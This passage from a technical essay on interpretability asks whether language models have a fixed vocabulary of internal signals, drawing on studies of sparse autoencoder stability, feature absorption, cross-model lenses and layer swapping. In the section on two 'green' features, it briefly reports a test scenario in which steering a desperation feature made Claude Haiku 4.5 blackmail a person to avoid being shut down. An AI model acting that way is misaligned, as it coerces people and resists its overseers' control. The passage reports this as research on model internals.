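Components' outputs are easier to name. Oskin recorded which tokens each component helped to predict across 1.5 million predictions, and found that nearly half of all components promote a set of tokens that tend to occur together in ordinary text. Only about one in a thousand promotes a single token. A component's share of the push towards a given token also varied fairly little between contexts, typically by about a quarter of its average. This is good evidence that what a component writes has a fixed meaning.

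The paper's strongest support for the sceptic may be its finding that a fixed linear map, which transforms the stream in the same way for every text, accounted for 74% of what a typical layer added. Oskin calls this carriage and regards it as the network's own housekeeping. The 74% figure compares lengths. It falls to about 55% using squared lengths, as researchers usually do for explained variance. When Oskin replaced one layer's output at the position being predicted with the map's estimate, the model still chose the same next token 92% of the time for the median layer.

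Much of the communication between components may therefore depend little on what any one component contributes on a given input. This counts against the claim that the details of those contributions are used, though the test replaced only one layer at a time and measured only the top token. The communication could still carry information, because a fixed map can move a signal for "French" from one direction to another. That would make it harder to argue that the direction for "French" is fixed across layers.

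### Unnameable and indeterminate signals

The leftover tokens show that many signals lack a convenient name, but those signals may still have a meaning. The facts about the network might determine a meaning that no language has a word for. Even when a word exists, the embedding comparison may have no token for it. Linguists call "can", "may" and "should" "modals", for example, but no token in the comparison stands for that category. Other signals may need a long description, or follow a rule that nobody could state usefully.

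You can also test the other three criteria on a vector that has no name. You can move it from one text to another, check whether it has the same effect, and count the components that respond. Names can even be misleading. Researchers misread Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature and gave it the wrong label, but it had a definite role throughout.

Indeterminacy is a different problem, and a richer vocabulary wouldn't solve it. In Lewis's two-state game, signal 1 could mean "the world is in state 1" or "perform act 1". We already have words for both, but in a signalling system the state, the signal and the act always occur together, so nothing in the game favours one reading over the other.

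To decide between such readings, an investigator needs a case in which they predict different results. The label "France" fitted both vectors in Claude equally well until researchers asked for a country other than the one the text implied. The results suggested that the earlier vector represents what the text implies, while the later one works more like an instruction.

A test of this kind may settle the meaning of some signals that now seem indeterminate. Other signals may correspond to properties that always occur together in the text the model ordinarily processes. An investigator could still separate these properties by editing activations, but the model's response might then depend on pathways that are inactive in normal use, and it is debatable whether such a response can show what the signal meant before the edit.

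## Whether the vocabulary belongs to the model or to the method

The researcher chooses how many features a sparse autoencoder returns, whatever the network, and the J-lens returns one vector for every token. The resulting lists can't by themselves show that a network has a fixed vocabulary. If it has one, researchers should get much the same list when they repeat a method, change its settings or switch to another method. But the method itself can also produce agreement, so agreement is weak evidence of a vocabulary unless it disappears in networks that don't have one.

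### Two dictionaries from the same activations

Before training, an autoencoder's weights are random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in the seed. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

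The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

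Runs may find different features because the network has more features than one dictionary can hold, but this explanation works only if some features are much harder to find than others. For example, there could be a core that nearly every run finds and a long tail of rare features. If every feature were equally easy to find, and 42% reappeared in any one other dictionary, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, and about 35% of features occurred in just one. Larger dictionaries would also overlap more if features were equally easy to find, because each would cover more of the full list, but they overlapped less.

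At least some of the unshared features are meaningful. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying texts where the feature is active. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary would have no reason to suspect that the first feature existed.

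Earlier work had found much less dependence on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU. Most of theirs used the newer TopK activation, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, and they also found more overlap between seeds with ReLU.

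### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model, the activations and the matching rule all differ.

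They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares of stable and unstable features depended on the type of autoencoder. Of the types in the table, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
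|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The dictionaries in the last two rows reconstruct the activations equally well, but the TopK dictionary has three times as many unstable features. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore appears more or less fixed depending partly on the autoencoder. Longer training doesn't eliminate the unstable features, since their share in the main setup levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

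However, the unstable features matter less to the model. They are active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. This still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable features did. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Much of the disagreement between seeds therefore concerns rare fragments of words, which fits the idea of a common core with a tail of rare features.

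Taken together, the unstable features still occupy much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features point in unrelated directions and 20 lie in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well.

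In a case like this, the network determines the subspace and the seed determines how the dictionary divides it. But the subspace of GPT-2's unstable features has about 60% of the whole stream's effective dimension, which is far too large for a single item of vocabulary. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Splitting and combining

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the number of features instead of the seed. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

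Researchers already knew that features split as dictionaries grow. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, can become three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If splitting were the only change, larger dictionaries would cover the same subjects as smaller ones, only in more detail.

Leask and colleagues inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to test whether the larger dictionaries also contain something new. An improvement in reconstruction means that the feature supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a decline means that the smaller dictionary now represents the same thing twice. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction. When a dictionary with 1,536 features was compared with one with 768, 657 features in the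 larger dictionary fell below this threshold. One of them is active on "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but a fixed vocabulary could still exist, just as English contains words that a pocket dictionary omits. Combined features are a more serious problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions of length one. A blue square is then the sum of two of them. A dictionary with these six features represents it with two active features, each at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. A dictionary with nine features, one for each coloured shape, needs only one active feature, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even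 though the network has only six directions.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the original feature's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

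The parts also resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of similar size, which is some evidence that they aren't arbitrary. But they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large dictionary's features are not simply sums of these parts. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

Some categories can't have their own feature in a ReLU dictionary, however large it is. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a ReLU feature can pick out a category exactly only if a flat boundary separates that category from everything else, because the feature is active on only one side of such a boundary. If a network stores "small", "medium" and "large" in that order along a line, no single feature can be active on "medium" alone. Two features can identify it together,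 one active above "small" and the other below "large". Comparing dictionaries one feature at a time could therefore miss agreement on categories that take more than one feature to identify.

### How a feature goes silent on "snake"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe how the sparsity penalty can make a general feature stop responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. They call this absorption. It can happen whenever one property implies another. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not respond to "snake" if another feature responds to that word specifically.

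Suppose the network has a direction $(1,\,0)$ for "starts with S" and a direction $(0,\,1)$ for "snake". Leaving aside everything else in the stream, it holds $(1,\,1)$ at "snake" and $(1,\,0)$ at "sextant", a word too rare to have its own feature in the dictionary. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words exactly:

| | Plain dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature: encoder | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
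| "Starts with S" feature: decoder | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Snake" feature: encoder | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| "Snake" feature: decoder | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations on "sextant" (S, snake) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations on "snake" (S, snake) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Penalty on "snake" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the "snake" feature contributes the S direction along with its own. The "starts with S" feature would be redundant on "snake", so its encoder subtracts the "snake" direction to keep it at zero. Training favours this solution because it lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Training a TopK autoencoder also favours absorption, because it frees one of the limited number of active features.

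A researcher who looks at the texts where the general feature is active finds only words that start with S, and so labels it "starts with S". The label is wrong for "snake", where the feature is inactive, and the researcher might conclude that the network doesn't register that word's first letter. But a component that reads along $(1,\,0)$ receives 1 from both words, so the exception is in the dictionary, not the network.

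Chanin and colleagues found a real case in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The main feature for words that start with S was active on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature typically was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

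Researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and measured its preference for the right answer. Ablating the "short" feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other. The effect was no longer significant once they removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction for S. So the model was using the S direction for "short", although the feature labeled S was inactive.

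Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs, so they would say that the silent feature still has a valid concept, "starts with S but isn't 'short'". They argue that a unit only appears to mix several concepts relative to the human vocabulary. This is a useful warning against treating every odd feature as a mistake. In this case, though, the ablation supports the ordinary category, "starts with S", because the network used the same direction for "short" as for other words that start with S.

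Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features, so enlarging a dictionary to fix incompleteness can make absorption worse. No dictionary feature identified first letters as accurately as an ordinary probe. This weakens the case for any particular dictionary more than the case for a code, because the network's direction for words starting with S was more regular than the dictionary's feature. Researchers could check this because they already knew which letter each word starts with. For most features, nobody has an independent list of cases to check against.

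### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A good method should find a vocabulary in a trained network but not in one with random weights. Automatic descriptions don't pass this test. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on randomly initialised transformers can still receive plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this finding and report the same result from their own experiment on an untrained GPT-2. This can happen because activations depend on which tokens are in the text even when the weights are random, so a feature can respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

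Agreement between seeds did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from the untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on the untrained model, the share of stable features fell sharply, whereas the trained model kept a large stable group across a wide range of cosine thresholds. This is the best evidence from dictionaries that the vocabulary belongs partly to the model. The autoencoder was the same in both cases, so the additional stability must come from how training changed the activations.

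Stability isn't enough to show that a vocabulary belongs to the model. If a researcher describes each activation using the directions along which activations vary most, in order, the list of directions is practically the same every time. This is true for trained and untrained networks alike, and nobody would call that list a vocabulary. Some newer dictionary designs raise a similar question. Researchers have tied features to typical data points, ordered them so that the first few must give a rough reconstruction on their own, or trained the dictionary on text that the model itself generated. These designs can make dictionaries more consistent, but the first two do so partly by ruling out alternatives in advance.

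Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. So a researcher can keep mostly reproducible features with little loss in reconstruction quality. But this training moved some features towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions also help with reconstruction.

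### The same words in different models

If a vocabulary reflects language and the world more than it reflects a particular network's training run, different networks should develop similar vocabularies. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, using J-lens vectors from 45 open-weight models that process language, images or both.

The models' streams have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes, so Murphy and Brostow compared how each model arranges its words. They computed the cosine between every pair of words in a set of 1,456, then scored the similarity of two models' tables of cosines on a scale where 1 means proportional and unrelated tables average 0. The angles are meaningful because the networks normalise the stream, so stretching some directions would change the normalised stream in a way that later weights can't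 undo.

Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the similarity in late layers was 0.78. The controls show how much of this could come from the method:

| What Murphy and Brostow compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors in late layers | 0.78 |
| The same, after removing patterns that word statistics predict | 0.72 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors after resetting all the layers to random weights | 0.57 |
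| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled in one model | 0.002 |

Using the same method on both models explains much, but not all, of their agreement. Even with random layers, the residual stream passes much of the unembedding through to the J-lens vectors unchanged, and models trained on similar text learn similar unembeddings. Most of the 0.78 score is therefore present before the layers are trained. But training the layers raises the score by 0.21, and when Murphy and Brostow removed the pattern in each model's unembedding, the remainder still agreed at 0.54.

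They also tested whether the vectors have similar effects. They found the rotation that best maps one model's J-lens vectors onto another's for 6,000 words, then applied it to the vectors for 300 other words. Adding a rotated vector to the second model's stream changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own vector, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78. A linear map fitted to the unembeddings alone reached 0.68, so the J-lens had only a small advantage in late layers, though its advantage was much larger in earlier layers. A rotation between the models' ordinary activations reached 0.81, so the agreement is not an artefact of the J-lens alone.

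Image classifiers provide a stricter test because they don't learn from text. Murphy and Brostow used 19 transformers trained only to sort images into 1,000 numbered categories, and treated each category's output weights like a token's unembedding. A language model's vector for a category name, rotated into a classifier, raised that category's score relative to the others by 3.1 nats, which multiplies its odds by about twenty. A rotation fitted on mismatched names had almost no effect. However, the classifier's own vector raised the score by 13.5 nats, so the transferred one had only 23% of the effect. Transfer from classifiers to language models reached 20%. Closely related categories also received about two-thirds of the increase, so the transferred vector mostly conveys the general kind of object.

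The agreement disappeared for image models trained without category labels. Murphy and Brostow added a classifier to each and compared the J-lens vectors' nearest neighbours with those in language models. The overlap was 0.140, below the 0.174 they got after resetting the image models' layers to random weights. But the same models' ordinary activations did agree with the language models, with an overlap of 0.215. Whether two networks appear to share a vocabulary can therefore depend on whether the investigator looks at activations or at effects on an output.

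The comparison also can't show whether the models use different items. The J-lens assigns a vector to every word on a preset list, and Murphy and Brostow gave both models the same list. Their results show that the models arrange these words similarly, but the models might do so without building their activations from one direction per word. Other researchers have avoided a preset list by matching dictionary features across language models with different architectures, but those features still depend on the dictionaries.

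### Models with few connections

OpenAI took a different approach in November 2025, training language models so that most of their weights are zero. Each unit connects to only a few others, so researchers can work out what it does by following its connections, relying less on a learned dictionary.

This works because zero weights give the stream natural axes, which an ordinary transformer lacks. Rotating the stream and the weights together would usually make the zeros nonzero. For example, rotating $(1,\,0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$. Training that requires most weights to be zero therefore favours particular axes, which gives investigators a reason to look there first.

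Such models can show that a transformer can work with units that people can identify from its weights. They don't show that ordinary models contain similar units, because the restriction on connections may have produced those units. Ordinary training doesn't impose this restriction, so an ordinary model could spread the same computation over many overlapping directions.

Sparse models would be more useful for understanding ordinary models if researchers used them to test dictionaries. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on a sparse model's activations alone and check whether it recovers the units identified from the model's connections. If it splits or combines them, the same faults in dictionaries for ordinary models are little evidence about whether those models have a vocabulary. If it recovers them reliably, disagreement between dictionaries for an ordinary model would be stronger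 evidence that the model has no vocabulary.

### The agreement that would settle it

The comparison has to be between directions, or small subspaces, in the same layer of the same model. Matching labels isn't enough, because two features called "France" may point in quite different directions. A general feature in one dictionary may correspond to several specific ones in another, so the comparison should also let a small group of features match a single one.

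For agreement between methods to show that the vocabulary belongs to the model, the methods need to have different biases. Two sparse autoencoders with different seeds both favour descriptions with few active features, so both can combine "blue" and "square" into one feature. Better evidence would come from comparing dictionaries, which depend on what occurs together in activations, with the J-lens, which depends on average effects on the output, and with parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights. Existing comparisons are limited. The small overlap between Claude's autoencoder features and its J-lens vectors doesn't show that the other features are artefacts, because the J-lens covers only concepts that fit in one token.

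The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.7, the second is 0.7 times the first plus a perpendicular part of length 0.71. A component that reads along that perpendicular part would receive a strong signal from the second vector and none from the first. Keeping the perpendicular part below 0.1 requires a cosine of at least 0.995. That may be too strict for noisy estimates, so a practical alternative is to swap the two directions inside the model and require that the inputs to later components change by no more than, say, 10%.

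The same comparison should fail in a network with random weights and in one where only the unembedding is trained. If most of the features that matter for the model's predictions passed in the trained network and few passed in these controls, the vocabulary would belong to the model. If the methods agreed only on subspaces, the model would determine the subspaces and the investigator would choose the items within them. If each method agreed only with itself, the vocabulary would belong to the method.

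## Whether every reader takes a signal the same way

Even if a network has a fixed list of signals, the same signal might stand for different things to different components, just as a cook and a stockbroker mean different things by "stock". Components that share a code can still use a signal for different purposes, as long as it stands for the same thing each time. Two cooks mean the same thing by "egg" even if one boils it and the other fries it. Investigators see only the components' responses, which can differ in either case, so it is hard to tell whether the meaning differs or only the use.

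### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, Anthropic published a case in which two features looked alike until researchers examined what they connect to. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". Two transcoder features that both seemed to stand for green were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both activated most strongly on computer code about the colour, and nearly all the tokens they directly promoted were related to green.

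The researchers then ranked each feature's later connections by virtual weight, adjusted for how strongly the features are active together. One feature connected to features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. The other connected to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green". Suppressing each feature gave these results:

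| Feature suppressed | "What is the color of grass?" | "What is the hex value of green?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hex feature | Still "Green" | Changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue) |
| Colour-name feature | Changed from "Green" to "Red" | Not reported |

Two other cases followed the same pattern. In one, the question was the colour of a sapphire, and three features all seemed to be about blue. Their connections suggested that one was for naming the colour blue, one for red, green and blue as a group, and one for colour in general. Suppressing only the first changed the answer, which became "red".

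The other case was a test scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses, and the researchers tried strengthening several features related to desperation. Only one made the model blackmail the person. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it.

To find out whether connections help more generally, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing just one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the ranking as

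$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{place of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, this improvement moves the right feature's average rank from 2.37 to 2.07, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Connections are therefore informative, but Opus was still far from reliable, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also chose groups in which similar-looking features had different effects, so the test doesn't show how common such groups are.

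### One meaning or two signals

You could say that both features mean green and differ only in use. A web designer who types 00FF00 and a botanist who writes "green" mean the same colour. On this reading, the network has one concept of green, and the transcoder happened to split it by context, as dictionaries often do.

Alternatively, the network may have two signals that researchers confused because they looked at when each feature is active and not at what responds to it. If a signal's content depends on what uses it, as Millikan proposed, then a signal that only hex-writing components use is about hex codes, and "green" was a poor label for it.

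The lists of connections can't be used to tell which of these possibilities is right, because they depend partly on which features are active together. Two features could write exactly the same direction, with one active in style sheets and the other in ordinary prose. Every reader would respond to them identically, and their virtual weights would be equal. Their ranked lists would still differ, because different later features are active in style sheets and in prose.

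The suppression results are better evidence. When the researchers suppressed the colour-name feature on the grass prompt, the model stopped answering "Green", although the hex feature was also active. This suggests that the components that name colours couldn't use the hex feature instead. But the researchers suppressed features by multiplying their activation by a negative number, which removes the feature's contribution to the stream and also subtracts its direction. If the two features' directions overlap, this would cancel part of what the hex feature added to the stream. Multiplying a weak activation by a negative number would also change little, so it matters how strongly the hex feature was active on this prompt.

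The overlap between the directions determines what each reader receives. Suppose the colour-name feature writes $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and the hex feature writes $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. A component that reads along $(1,\,0)$ receives 0.8 from either, so for that component they are the same signal. A component that reads along $(0.8,\,0.6)$ receives 1 from the colour-name feature and 0.28 from the hex feature. The same pair of vectors could then carry a general signal for green and two specialised ones.

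Researchers could test this by removing only what the colour-name feature writes on the grass prompt, then adding the hex feature's direction at the same strength. If the answer returned to "Green", it would mean that colour-naming components respond to either signal. It would also help to have the result missing from the table, because if suppressing the colour-name feature also changed the hex code, that feature would be more than a signal for naming colours.

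A further test could show whether readers with different functions interpret a signal the same way. Researchers could move a "green" vector gradually towards "blue" and record when the readers that produce the colour word and those that produce the hex code each switch. If both switch at about the same point, the two groups probably divide colours in the same way. If the hex code changes much earlier, the signal has a different range of meaning for each group.

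### The same neurons for and against

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, studied a related possibility, which is that the same units can support an output in one case and oppose it in another. The idea rests on a sum. If a change to the input alters an activation by $\delta$, its effect on an output score $q$ is approximately

$$\tau_q = \ell_q\cdot\delta = \sum_k t_k$$

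where $\ell_q$ is the score's sensitivity to the activation and $t_k$ is the contribution of unit or group $k$. The contributions can have opposite signs. Suppose two groups contribute 3 and −2 to one score, and 3 and 2 to another. The total effects are 1 and 5. If you weaken the second group's response by 10%, they become 1.2 and 4.8. The same intervention has therefore made the input change matter more for one score and less for the other.

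Shu tested this prediction in a vision transformer that classifies images. The input change was a faint texture blended into the background of a bird photograph, with the bird itself left alone. Each score was the difference between the model's scores for two species. Using one set of images, Shu chose two groups of 384 neurons from a layer of 3,072, one group for each score. Shu then weakened each group's response to the texture by 10% on 264 new images and measured the change in the size of the texture's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a logit (the unit of the raw scores):

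| Group weakened | American coot minus brambling | Black swan minus ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group chosen for the coot score | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group chosen for the swan score | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Both scores came from the same run of the model, so the image, the weights and the weakened neurons were identical. In a related test on the same layer and images, weakening a chosen group of neurons increased the texture's effect by 22.23, while weakening random neurons with matching strength reduced it by 11.13 and weakening the best block of neighbouring neurons reduced it by 2.39.

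However, the effects are very small. Together, the four changes amount to less than a thousandth of a logit, which would change the odds between two classes by under 0.1%. These effects are also averages, and individual images varied a lot. Only 97 of the 264 images showed both shifts for the coot group, and 115 showed both for the swan group.

This result is evidence against labelling neurons as supporting or opposing something in general, but not against a shared code, because each "readout" in the experiment is a difference between output scores, not a component that reads the stream. A signal with a fixed meaning can raise one score and lower another. For example, a signal for France should make "Paris" more likely and "Beijing" less likely.

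Shu's experiments on language models are closer to the question. The prompts gave each of two named entities an attribute, and Shu found a direction that indicated whether the two attributes were the same. Shu then divided the hidden units of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B into four blocks. In every block, a direction fitted on questions about one entity perfectly separated "same" from "different" on questions about the other, for 256 new pairs of names. Shu calls this shared encoding.

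The test is good evidence that the direction carries the same information under both questions, but weaker evidence that the network keeps several copies. In a space without natural axes, a typical direction has about a quarter of its squared length in each quarter of the coordinates, so a single strong signal would be detectable in all four blocks. The test also uses a kind of probe rather than the components that would have to read the signal.

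In another experiment, Shu added the same vector for this relation to two differently worded versions of a prompt, and measured how it shifted the model's choice between "red" and "blue" depending on which entity the prompt asked about. In Qwen, the average shift was 6.5 thousandths of a logit with one wording and −1.8 thousandths with the other. Qwen still chose the correct word 81.7% of the time with the second wording, so it hadn't just failed at the task. In Llama, the shift was positive with both wordings, at 2.4 and 2.2 thousandths.

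This is a more serious problem for a shared code than the bird result, because the vector had opposite effects on the same choice. But the two wordings also differed in length and in the position of the question, so later components read the vector alongside different activity in the rest of the stream. Nonlinear components such as gated neurons can reverse their contribution when that other activity changes. This may explain the reversal, and the added vector could still stand for the same relation in both prompts.

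### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Readers at different depths raise a separate problem, because a direction might stand for one thing in layer 5 and another in layer 25. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, ignores this possibility. It takes the stream vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. The actual output scores from a stream vector $h_\ell$ are

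$$\text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'\ge \ell}F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U$$

where $F_{\ell'}$ is what layer $\ell'$ adds and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens replaces the whole sum with zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

This produces sensible guesses at the next word only if the middle layers already represent words along the directions that the unembedding reads.

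In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to its intermediate layers, works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read, not a plausible next word. The lens is also biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities it gave to tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differ from those of a 12-billion-parameter one by 0.0068 bits.

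Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer before applying the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the stream, and $b_\ell$ stands in for what later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues trained both to make the result match the model's own final output. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in every model family they tested, and had much less bias. A translation learned for one layer also usually worked on nearby layers with little loss of accuracy. The loss tended to be smaller when the overall patterns of activations in the two layers were more similar (rank correlation −0.78).

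These results suggest that the layers' coordinate systems drift gradually. But because $A_\ell$ is trained to match the final output, it can predict the results of later computation as well as translate between coordinate systems. If a vector for "spider" in the middle layers usually leads the model to say "web", the best $A_\ell$ might map it directly to "web". Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this by finding the directions that most affect the lens and ablating them in the model. Ablating them also tended to have unusually large effects on the model's output, so the lens depends on information that the model uses. This doesn't show whether later components read that information in the form the lens gives it.

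### Directions that change with depth

Some studies measure the drift for individual concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) defines a concept's direction as the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. The directions at the first and last layers of the range where a concept forms had an average cosine of only 0.285. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most directions used to steer a model were nearly at right angles to their counterparts from distant layers. One exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

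The original signal can survive intact even when the cosine is low. Suppose an early layer writes $(1,\,0)$ for "French", and later layers respond by adding $(0,\,2)$. The direction for "French" is now $(1,\,2)$, which has a cosine of 0.45 with the original. Apart from normalisation, a late component that reads along $(1,\,0)$ still receives the same value as an early one. Later layers could produce the average cosine of 0.285 without removing anything, by adding a perpendicular vector about 3.4 times as long as the original.

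Distinguishing adding from turning requires comparing many directions at once. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, did this in 12-layer models with GPT-2 small's dimensions. Oskin fitted a rotation between layers using the activations for ordinary tokens, then applied it to concept directions left out of the fitting. The rotation accounted for 93% of the variation in where these directions ended up in the next layer, so the concepts mostly turn together, keeping their angles to one another.

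Oskin also explains why the middle layers might avoid the unembedding's directions. Attention averages vectors from several positions. If those vectors lay along the unembedding's directions, averaging would mix the prediction for one position into the prediction for another. Oskin found that rotating the heads' value vectors 10 degrees towards those directions damaged next-word prediction 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. With the averaging removed, the ratio fell to 1.05. Avoiding those directions would explain why the logit lens reveals little in the middle layers of such models, even if those layers have an orderly vocabulary.

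The choice of coordinate system seems arbitrary. Models that differed only in their random seed represented concepts in coordinate systems about 90 degrees apart, even after Oskin aligned their unembeddings. Oskin also built a fixed rotation into the middle of models before training, and thirteen different rotations produced equally good models. As in Lewis's signalling game, any convention works if writers and readers share it. The rotation result also means that a network can easily learn to use different directions in its first and second halves.

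### Skipping and swapping layers

If neighbouring layers share a code, a layer should still work when its input comes from a slightly different depth. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, using Llama 2 and BERT without retraining. They skipped middle layers, reversed them, put them in random order, and ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged the results. Performance fell gradually in each case, but it collapsed when they skipped early layers. They concluded that the middle layers share a representation space, and that the first and last few layers use different ones.

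Their results also show that the middle layers don't all do the same job. Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the central one hurt performance more than skipping those layers, and quickly reduced it to the level of guessing. Layer order mattered most for mathematical and reasoning problems. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025), shuffling ten of a model's middle layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only to 9.1.

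But a model can tolerate a swap without its layers sharing a code. Suppose one layer adds $f(x)$ and the next adds $g$ of whatever it receives. The results in the two orders are

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x+f(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + g(x) + f\big(x+g(x)\big)$$

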